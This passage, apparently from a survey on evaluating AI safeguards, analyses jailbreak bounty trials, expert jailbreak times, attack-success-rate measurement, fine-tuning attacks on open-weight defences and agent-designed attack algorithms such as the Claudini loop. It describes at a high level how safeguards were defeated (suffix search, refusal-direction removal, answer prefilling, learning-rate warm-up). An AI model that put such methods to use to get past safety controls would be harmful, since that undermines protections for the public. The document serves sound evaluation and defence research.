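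Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all or nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks than about isolated bad answers because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with most of them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. An Anthropic post with the same main title (2025) gives the results of a public demo. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a cheaper successor meant for everyday use.

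| Trial | People | Estimated combined hours | Largest prize | Total paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, two months | 183 active | 4,720 | $15,000 | $95,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demo, February 2025, seven days | 339 | 3,700 | $20,000 | $55,000 | Four participants passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Production-grade system, 2026 paper | Not stated | 1,736 | $35,000 | Not stated | One attack answered more than five of eight questions; none answered all eight |

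The hours are estimates. For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short intervals and counted those in which a tester used the system. They then adjusted the total using a survey of testers' self-reported hours. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the self-reports may have inflated the estimate.

The number of testers also depends on who is counted. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, but fewer than half of those invited (183) made at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

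The prototype's testers submitted 113 reports. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. By this standard, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none contained answers to all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful tester got answers to six across all of their own reports. Testers got an answer to the easiest question in more than 30 reports and to the hardest in four, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

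The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude website, which made it far too strict to release. Its record of 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't apply to the later, more permissive versions.

The payouts come to about $20 per estimated hour in the first trial and $15 in the demo. Most participants earned little or nothing, so hiring experts for the same time would probably cost more than the prize money.

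### Different measures, different rankings

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the defence. The last-generation version checks requests and answers separately, and the exchange classifier checks each answer together with its request. The two-stage version saves money by sending only suspicious exchanges to its more expensive classifier. The production-grade version saves more by using signals from inside the guarded model for the first check.

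An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers reported how long each attack took to develop.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Reported development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
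| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 33 hours on average for all five |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 30 hours |

The production-grade system is the strongest by vulnerabilities per attempt, and the exchange classifier is the strongest by average development time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the time to the quickest success against each of the four systems, and the longest of these times is 30 hours. So somebody found the exchange classifier's other vulnerability in less than 30 hours, although its universal jailbreak took 100. The time per success varied by a factor of more than three even with the same defence and the same bounty.

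The counts are too small to settle the ranking. At the last-generation rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a system no better than the last generation would still show one vulnerability or none in about 12% of trials this size, and a system no better than the two-stage version would do so in 48%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a tester may send hundreds of variations on one idea, so the uncertainty is probably greater. The trial gives some evidence that the production-grade system improves on the last generation, but almost none that it improves on the two-stage version.

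Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, but their trial results count only attacks that answered all eight. Under the majority definition, the one attack on the production-grade system would count as universal.

Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues. They report no comparable result for the production-grade system, which had about a third as many attempts.

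### Four winners among 339

The public demo shows most clearly how much testers differ. Four of the 339 participants (1.2%) got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that only one of the four, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak, and it considered another winner's attack borderline. Anthropic's chart shows all 339 passing the first question, so the total may leave out people who never passed it, in which case the share of everyone who tried would be lower.

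Participants in the contest spent about 3,700 hours combined and produced one universal jailbreak. That is about 925 hours for each participant who passed all eight questions, though the average participant spent only about 11 hours. Anthropic doesn't say how long the winners spent, so these figures measure the effort of all participants, not the time needed for a winning attack.

The demo also shows why the number of testers matters. Suppose Anthropic had invited a random group of $n$ of the 339 participants, and $k$ of the 339 were capable of a given result. The chance that the group would include at least one of them is

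$$P=1-\binom{339-k}{n}\bigg/\binom{339}{n}$$

| Participants invited | Chance that someone passes all eight ($k=4$) | Chance of a universal jailbreak ($k=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 3% |
| 50 | 47% | 15% |
| 170 | 94% | 50% |
| 339 | 100% | 100% |

With ten testers, most likely nobody would have passed all eight questions. Even with half the participants, Anthropic would have missed the universal jailbreak half the time. These estimates treat the winning team as one participant, and assume that the winners didn't rely on help from the others and would have done equally well in a smaller contest.

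Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the contest. All four successes came on the sixth and seventh days, so a shorter contest would have missed them. Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day, so the late successes may be due to the money as well as the extra time.

A few strong testers can't always replace a crowd, as the 2025 contest with more than 500 participants also showed.

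An automatic grader told participants in the demo whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. For both reasons, the same attack would probably have taken longer outside the demo.

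### Expert times at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025 and draws on tests by a few specialists instead of a crowd. The institute, a government body, tests leading models, often with their developers. It found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested and recorded how much expert time each jailbreak took.

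The institute's best-known comparison concerns two unnamed models released six months apart. Experts tried to get each model to give answers about the misuse of biology. They needed 10 minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one, a roughly 40-fold increase. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, reported that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Recent models from different developers took between 30 minutes and five hours.

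Davies attributes the longer times mainly to developers' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to smarter models. To support this, the institute cites a public contest on agent security that it ran with Gray Swan, in which models' scores on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

The newest result, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is less precise. The card describes the most intensive safeguard testing the company had yet done for a release. OpenAI used human experts, outside testers and more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single GPU. According to the security company Penligent's account of the card, the institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed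 the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

### What hours leave out

The institute's experts broke the earlier model in 10 minutes because they could find and apply an attack that was already public. The later model took them seven hours, which included inventing an attack. If nobody had published the earlier attack, the gap between the two models might have been much smaller. Once someone publishes the attack on the later model, the next person may need only minutes to break it, although its defence hasn't changed.

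Attackers also get better. Davies says the institute's team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. An hour of expert work in late 2025 may therefore achieve more than an hour a year earlier, in which case the 40-fold figure understates the improvement in safeguards. Nobody has measured how much this offsets the effect of the public attack. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

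Automated tools make testers' hours even harder to compare. Participants in the production-grade trial made about 114 attempts per estimated hour, or nearly two a minute. Few people could write that many careful messages by hand, so software probably sent many of them. An hour spent running such software isn't comparable to an hour of typing in a chat window, and there is no agreed way to convert GPU hours into either.

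The time spent finding a jailbreak also doesn't measure how useful it is to an attacker. Two jailbreaks that took equally long to find could differ greatly in usefulness, because attacks can lower the model's accuracy by different amounts. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of a kind that had got past the last-generation classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

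Hours are more informative when the same team uses the same methods throughout. The gap between 10 minutes and five hours on a single model shows that its developer had protected one topic much better than the rest, even if the absolute figures are hard to interpret. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI similarly tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably.

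The time needed to break a defence also indicates which attackers it is likely to stop. A safeguard that takes a specialist seven hours to break will stop most people who try for an evening, but not a determined group with experience and money. Evaluators can use past times to decide how long a test needs to be. The four universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's last-generation system took an average of 27 hours each, so a tester who finds nothing in a day has learned very little about whether a similar system has one.

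## How attempt limits, random seeds and graders change the score

Automated attackers, like people, find more successful attacks when they get more tries. A published attack success rate may be the share of single attempts that worked, or the share of targets for which at least one of 200 attempts worked. On one set of runs from 2026, the second figure is more than fifty times the first. A score can therefore change a lot even when the attack method stays the same, whereas in the A3 search a longer time limit helped by allowing a different algorithm.

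### One attempt, ten and a hundred

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with a chart of results on Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark from Gray Swan. Gray Swan had collected attacks from a public contest and kept those that worked on several models. The chart shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Willison (2025) transcribed it in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The last column below shows what the success rate within ten attempts would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success as the first.

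| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 53.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 73.7% |

Narisetty and colleagues wrongly attribute the Opus 4.5 figures to coding environments and to Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that Shade's success rate in coding environments was 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200.

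The last column uses the formula applied earlier to a crowd of contestants, $1-(1-p)^k$, with $k$ attempts in place of $n$ people. For 100 attempts it predicts over 99% for all five models, far above what Gray Swan measured. The likeliest reason is that some targets are much harder than others. If target $i$ falls to a single attempt with probability $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $n$ targets, then

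$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]\;\leq\;1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

The two sides are equal only when $k$ is 1 or all targets are equally hard. Otherwise, many of the extra attempts go to easy targets that an earlier attempt has already broken.

Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%. The success rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34.1% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred, which almost exactly matches the Opus 4.5 figures. Other mixtures would fit too, and similar attacks probably tend to fail together, which would also hold down the success rate over many attempts. But if something like this split is right, a thousand attempts from the same collection would break hardly any more targets than a hundred, while a new kind of attack might break some of the rest.

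The number of attempts also changes how far apart two models appear. Gemini 3 Pro's rate is 2.7 times that of Opus 4.5 at one attempt and 1.5 times at a hundred.

Anthropic has since stopped using ART because its newer models had come close to a perfect score. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports a replacement benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. The formula would predict about 38% for Sol within 15 attempts. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because contestants had developed some of the attacks against that model.

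### Counting attempts or counting targets

The Opus 5 card also reports two scores for the same runs, the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. These results are for models with reasoning switched on and no added safeguards. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the first two settings and ten in the browser.

| Setting | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
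|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |

In coding, Opus 5 looks more than twelve times as robust as Opus 4.8 by the first measure but less than twice as robust by the second. In the browser, the attack success rate per attempt against Sonnet 5 is a quarter of the rate against Opus 5, but attacks succeeded in only two fewer scenarios.

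The computer-use row is direct evidence that targets differ in how easy they are to attack. Its 0.54% rate is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario. Some of this clustering probably occurs because the attacker refines its attacks and tends to repeat one that works.

When few attacks succeed, chance can also make a safeguard look harmful. When Anthropic added probes that inspect incoming material for injections, the share of successful coding attacks on Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes seem unlikely to help an attacker, so the rise is probably due to chance.

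The right measure depends on the attacker's situation. The success rate per attempt matters most to someone who plants a single text on a public web page that thousands of agents will read. If an attacker can keep trying against one company's agent, the scenario count is more relevant because it shows whether any attempt succeeds. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get 200 tries at a known target without risking detection, so the scenario count describes an unusually well-placed attacker.

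A third way of counting is to report the share of individual attacks that succeed. In a post on browser security, Anthropic gives an attacker 100 attempts per environment and reports that 8.0% of all attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The chance that at least one of the 100 attempts in an environment succeeds could be much higher.

Comparing figures from successive system cards is riskier still. With reasoning on, Opus 4.5 resisted all of Shade's computer-use attacks, even at 200 attempts. For its successor, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports attack success rates of 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In coding, the rate fell from 10.0% for Opus 4.5 to 0% for Opus 4.6, then rose to 57.5% (23 of 40 scenarios) for Opus 4.8. The models' robustness is unlikely to have changed this much. Anthropic had promised stronger attacks after Opus 4.5's perfect score, and Gray Swan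 keeps improving Shade. The coding attacks on Opus 5 were also optimised on earlier models and then transferred, so the 13 of 40 scenarios it lost may understate what an attacker tuned against Opus 5 could do.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates support no conclusion. They set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to measure.

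Their main example of the first kind of failure is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Generation exploitation, which only varies the settings that govern how the model samples its answers, scored 89%. GCG, the gradient-guided search, scored 31%. But Huang and colleagues drew 392 answers per question for the first attack, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while GCG got one answer per question. If $J(R)$ is 1 when the grader counts answer $R$ as harmful, the two attacks were estimating roughly

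$$\alpha_{392}=P\Big(\max_{j\leq 392}J(R_j)=1\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\alpha_1=P\big(J(R)=1\big)$$

where the probability runs over questions and sampled answers. A question that gets a harmful answer only 1% of the time will get at least one in 392 tries with probability 98%. GCG might still be the weaker attack, but these two numbers can't show it. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts as well, using the suffixes it produces along the way.

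Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment, drawing 49 answers to each of 100 questions at each of 49 settings. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% at almost every setting. The best-of-49 rate, which is the share of questions with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries, rose with the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of a harmful answer on many questions but raised it slightly above zero on others, which is enough when there are 49 tries. For example, if one question has a 40% chance and another has 0%, the average is 20% and the best-of-49 rate is 50%. If both have a 20% chance, the average is the same but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

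This makes plain repetition a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 questions from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and asked Llama 2 each one, unaltered, 50 times at a high temperature. The grader judged at least one answer harmful for 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies did not use identical graders, so the five-point gap means little. Anyone who claims that a new jailbreak works should still show that it beats repeating the unaltered question.

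### Random seeds and small changes of settings

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order in which a program reads its training data. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that changing only the seed could overturn a defence's published result.

They studied two defences for models whose weights anyone can download. The attacker fine-tunes the model, which means training it further to remove its safeguards. RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into noise. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first suppresses a model's knowledge of weapons and then trains it to resist attempts to restore that knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues called TAR the first method to withstand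 the rigorous attacks they had considered, which comprised 28 fine-tuning set-ups.

For TAR, the score is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of their fine-tuning attacks failed completely and a third reached about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran the same three attacks five times each, using the designers' code and a different seed each time. The published figures fell within the range they obtained, but each attack's best run exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the undefended model.

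The original RepNoise code did not shuffle the training data, so every run gave the same result. Once Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, the most successful attack run out of five made the model almost as harmful as its undefended version at two of the three learning rates. An attacker who holds the weights can repeat a run in private, test each result and keep the best, so the best run matters more than the average. If an attack fails in 60% of runs, someone who tries it once will usually see it fail, but five runs will all fail only about 8% of the time.

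Other small changes had effects of similar size:

- **Training software.** Replacing the designers' own training program with a standard one from the company Hugging Face made the attacks on both defences more consistent, and generally more successful.
- **Warm-up.** TAR produces enormous gradients in the first steps of fine-tuning, which appear to wreck the model before it can relearn anything. Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30 and lowered it again afterwards. The attack then recovered most of the lost accuracy every time.
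- **Question format.** On TAR's first version, accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45% without any fine-tuning, once the evaluators wrapped each question in the model's usual chat format and read the whole answer. A second version of TAR fixed this, but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Fine-tuning TAR on biology text it was never meant to forget also brought back much of the hazardous knowledge, so the defence had evidently hidden that knowledge rather than removed it. Tamirisa and colleagues' headline figure was an average over all 28 set-ups, 20 of which were variations of one attack on one dataset. Such an average overstates robustness because an attacker can choose the set-up that works.

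Qi and colleagues acknowledge that both defences may still make attacks harder, and that later versions may do better. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks without any fine-tuning greatly increase harmful answers from models protected by more recent defences. One attack removes the internal signal associated with refusals, and another writes the beginning of the model's answer.

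### Errors by the grader

A program that grades free text makes two kinds of mistake. Let $t$ be the share of real successes it recognises, $f$ the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, and $\alpha$ the true success rate for single answers. On average, the measured rate will be

$$\mathrm{ASR}=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that a grader can be equally accurate on two models and still rank them wrongly. In their example, the attack really succeeds half the time on both models, and the grader is right about 80% of answers from each:

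| Model | Real successes recognised ($t$) | Failures counted as successes ($f$) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Model B looks 14 points less safe only because the grader makes different errors on its answers. Earlier researchers found such a difference in practice. Graders often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. Attacks that append nonsense text may also get inflated scores, because they can provoke confused answers that a grader counts as compliance.

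The length of the target model's output also affects the score. HarmBench found that measured success rates fell as the model produced more text, and Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the grader's error rate changes with length. If so, a model that gives long answers and one that gives short answers could get different scores even when the answers are equally harmful.

False alarms inflate the measured success rate most when real successes are rare and attempts are many. Suppose no attack works, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time. With 200 attempts per scenario, an evaluator would record $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, of the scenarios as broken. In the browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic graded attacks with a language model that it knew might raise false alarms. By the time it tested Opus 5, it had switched to a program that checks whether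 the injected action took place.

Comparing graders directly with people would show how large these errors are, but researchers rarely measure a grader's accuracy separately for each target model, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, and many never define what counts as a success. Qi and colleagues used both GPT-4o and people to extract TAR's answers from free text, and both methods gave an accuracy above 45%. The standard scoring rule, which looked only at the model's first token, had produced the misleading figure.

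### Questions that aren't harmful

Even with a perfect grader, a success rate is misleading if the test asks the wrong questions. The 160 questions in the comparison of 17 jailbreaks were meant to ask for content that breaks the usage policies of large AI companies. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak, and up to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues examined those categories and found that one supposedly harmful question asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten questions about political activity, might break it for seven and clearly would not for two. The comparison had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-4 in this category and treated them as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

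Changing the questions or the grading rule breaks the comparison with earlier results. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic added conversations about influence operations and began to count partial help as harmful. It cautions that older models' scores may differ from those in earlier cards because it routinely updates its tests.

### Why text is harder to score than images

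Free text has no single correct label, unlike a photograph, so someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that even people struggle with this, because a non-expert can't tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. It also isn't clear what should count as an attack. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness.

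Using a language model as the grader creates two further problems. An attack may mislead the grader as well as the model, which is why AgentDojo uses programs as judges instead. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the grader will also score well even if both fail to flag the same harmful answers. If the defence uses the grader itself as its filter, it gets a perfect score because every answer it lets through has already passed the grader.

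Rando and colleagues acknowledge the contrary view that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because the developer only has to prevent one kind of behaviour whatever the context. Even if the defender's goal is simpler, an evaluator still has to decide whether a particular answer counts as that behaviour. Their own argument applies less to prompt injection, where a program can often check the result. For scientific work, they recommend narrow problems with precise definitions, like the one the pixel cap once provided for images. Demonstrations against real products can still be worthwhile without a precise measure if the harm is plain.

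### What another team needs to know

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. To reproduce a rate, another team would need at least the following:

- The exact version of the model and the date of the test, since companies update their models without notice, together with the system prompt, sampling settings and active safeguards.
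- The attack's code and settings, and whether anyone tuned it on this model, on other models or on the test scenarios themselves.
- The number of attempts per goal, whether the attacker learned from failures, and whether the rate counts attempts, encountered attacks or goals.
- The number of seeds, with the best and worst results as well as the average.
- The full set of questions or scenarios, and the written rule that makes an answer a success.
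- The grader's version and prompt, and its error rates for each model and each attack, measured against a sample that qualified people have labelled.
- A record of every attempt, including the model's full output. With that record, another team could apply a different attempt limit or a better grader without running the attack again. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own comparison because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

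## AI agents that design and tune attacks

A3, the automated search from 2021, could only choose among techniques that people had listed for it. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, isn't restricted to such a list. It can read a defence's source code, write an attack and revise it after seeing the result. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how well agents do this work, which Tramèr and colleagues had expected in 2020 to remain a job for people.

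### Textbook exercises and real research code

Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench (2025) to test agents on defended image classifiers. They used a text classifier and GPT-4o to narrow more than 600,000 papers to 1,652 that might describe defences. From these they picked, partly by hand, 211 that came with code and differed enough from one another. After hours of manual work, they could run the defences from only 46 of these papers. The 46 papers supplied 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences exist in more than one version.

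For comparison, Carlini and colleagues added 24 defences from a Google self-study course. These are also published defences, but the course presents them as short, clean exercises that are easy to analyse.

The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change them, and has to return altered images. It breaks a defence if accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack. A classifier that starts at 90% counts as broken at 44%, even if a better attack would reduce it to zero. A defence that keeps more than half its accuracy against every allowed attack can't be broken, so a perfect score may be impossible. The benchmark tests whether an agent can seriously damage a defence, which is easier than finding the defence's true robust accuracy.

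| Agent | Textbook-style defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the March 2025 preprint and the others from the conference version published that July. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 perform almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many of the research defences, so an evaluation that used only the exercises would have missed most of the difference.

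The preprint shows where the attacks failed. Carlini and colleagues gave each agent four tasks that follow the order in which a person would work:

1. Get the defence's code to take an image and return class probabilities.
2. Make that calculation differentiable, so that it has a gradient.
3. Take a single step along the gradient, to check that it points somewhere useful.
4. Extend the single step to a full attack with many steps, such as PGD.

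Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first task on 31 of the 51 research defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore came at the first task, before it had begun any attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

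Other failures had more to do with attacking. In one case, the agent invented a gradient for a component that had none, and the invented gradient was unrelated to the classifier's decision. When a defence's gradients were misleading, the agent never found the right repair, although human experts had known how to solve this problem since 2018. Giving the agent the paper that introduced the defence didn't help, and giving it a published attack on the defence made no significant difference, so the failures evidently didn't come from a lack of information.

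The attempts cost $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1, so an evaluator could afford to run an agent even if it usually failed.

The published scores end with Opus 4, a 2025 model, and the project's public run logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, end with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so current agents could probably do much better than 37%.

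### A loop that rewrites attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave agents working code from the start. They collected in one library 33 attacks on language models, published from 2019 to 2026. Of these, 21 work directly on tokens, eight search over continuous mixtures of tokens, and four use no gradients. The researchers then asked agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write better attacks.

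The method is called autoresearch, after a project by Andrej Karpathy in which a coding agent edits a program, runs an experiment and uses the score to decide what to try next. In *Claudini*, the program is an attack with white-box access. It looks for a suffix that makes the model produce a chosen sequence of tokens, $t_1,\dots,t_T$. The score is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the sequence:

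$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i\mid \text{prompt},\ \text{suffix},\ t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A lower loss is better for the attacker, and $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives each token of the target. One round of the loop goes like this:

1. The agent reads its log of earlier attempts, the code of existing attacks and the results so far.
2. It writes a new attack algorithm as a separate program.
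3. It runs the program on a fixed benchmark. The instructions forbid it to change the target model, the length of the suffix or the computing budget.
4. It saves the code, notes the main idea and what to try next, and returns to step 1.

Panfilov and colleagues limit the budget for each attack by arithmetic operations. For a model with $N$ parameters (not counting those that convert tokens into numbers) and $n$ tokens of input and output, they estimate

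$$C_{\text{forward}}=2Nn,\qquad C_{\text{backward}}=4Nn$$

For a model with 7 billion parameters, a forward and a backward pass over 25 tokens together take about $10^{12}$ operations. The comparison of methods has a budget of $10^{17}$ operations, which would allow about 95,000 pairs of passes. An attack that needs no gradients skips the backward pass, so it can make three times as many tries. Giving every attack the same number of operations is fairer than giving each the same number of steps, since one step can take far more computation in some algorithms than in others.

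Panfilov and colleagues used the loop in two ways. In one run, the agent tried to jailbreak GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights that checks content against a safety policy. In the other, the agent developed algorithms on ordinary models, with random tokens as targets. Panfilov and colleagues then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a defended model that was not used in the run. Random targets prevent an algorithm from relying on tricks that only work for jailbreaks, such as concentrating on the first word of a compliant answer.

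They also tested the final algorithms on random targets that the agent had not used during development. The agent had not used two of the five models in this comparison either.

### How much classical tuning achieves

An agent that tries 100 versions of an attack might beat older attacks just because nobody had tuned them as thoroughly. To check this, Panfilov and colleagues tuned 25 of the existing methods with Optuna, a standard program that searches for good settings without changing the algorithm. Each method got 100 trials, the same number of experiments as the agent had in total. They then measured the 12 best on the new targets.

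| Attack | Average loss on new targets | Typical probability of a target token |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, untuned | 4.43 | 1.2% |
| GCG, tuned | 3.26 | 3.8% |
| Best existing method, untuned | 3.23 | 4.0% |
| Best existing method, tuned | 2.51 | 8.1% |
| Best agent-designed method | 1.85 | 15.7% |

GCG dates from 2023, and many later methods are attempts to improve on it. Tuned GCG was about as good as the best of the 33 methods was without tuning. A researcher who compared a new attack with untuned GCG could therefore mistake the effect of better settings for that of a better algorithm.

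The agent's best method beat the best untuned one by 1.38. Tuning existing methods with Optuna gained 0.72, just over half of that. The remaining 0.66 is better evidence than the full 1.38 that changing the algorithm itself helped, though an agent that can read results and reason about them might also choose settings better than Optuna does.

Llama-2-7B was an exception to the average result. On that model, the agent's best method had a loss of 4.17, while tuned GCG reached 3.05 and several untuned methods also did better than the agent's. An evaluator who tested that model with only the agent's attack would have overestimated its robustness.

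Tuning can also make an attack worse. For ADC, a method that searches over continuous mixtures, tuning lowered the loss on Qwen-2.5-7B from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on the other four models. The average loss rose from 4.47 to 6.03. The tuned settings evidently suited only some of the conditions an evaluator might meet, so a tuned baseline needs new test cases as much as an agent's attack does.

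The ranking may also be unfair to some older attacks. Nine of the 33 attacks had parts designed specifically for jailbreaks, such as a reward from a model that judges harmfulness. Panfilov and colleagues removed most of these parts because they wanted to compare only how well each method searches for tokens. They warn that a method that ranks poorly may still be a good jailbreak.

### The baseline that rose between versions

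Panfilov and colleagues published the first version of *Claudini* in March 2026 and the latest in November. The existing attacks did far better in the later version:

| Target model | Attack | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Best existing | At most 10% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Best agent-designed | 40% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Best existing | 56% | 82% |
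| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Best agent-designed | 100% | 100% |

Both sets of figures appear on the website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. One abstract by Panfilov and colleagues gives 40% compared with at most 10%, while a second listing of *Claudini* gives 80% compared with less than 50%.

Panfilov and colleagues don't explain in the November version why the existing attacks improved. They used more kinds of agent than in March, when they used only Claude Code, but this shouldn't affect attacks that people had designed. They may have tuned the existing attacks better, added stronger ones, allowed more computation or changed what counted as success.

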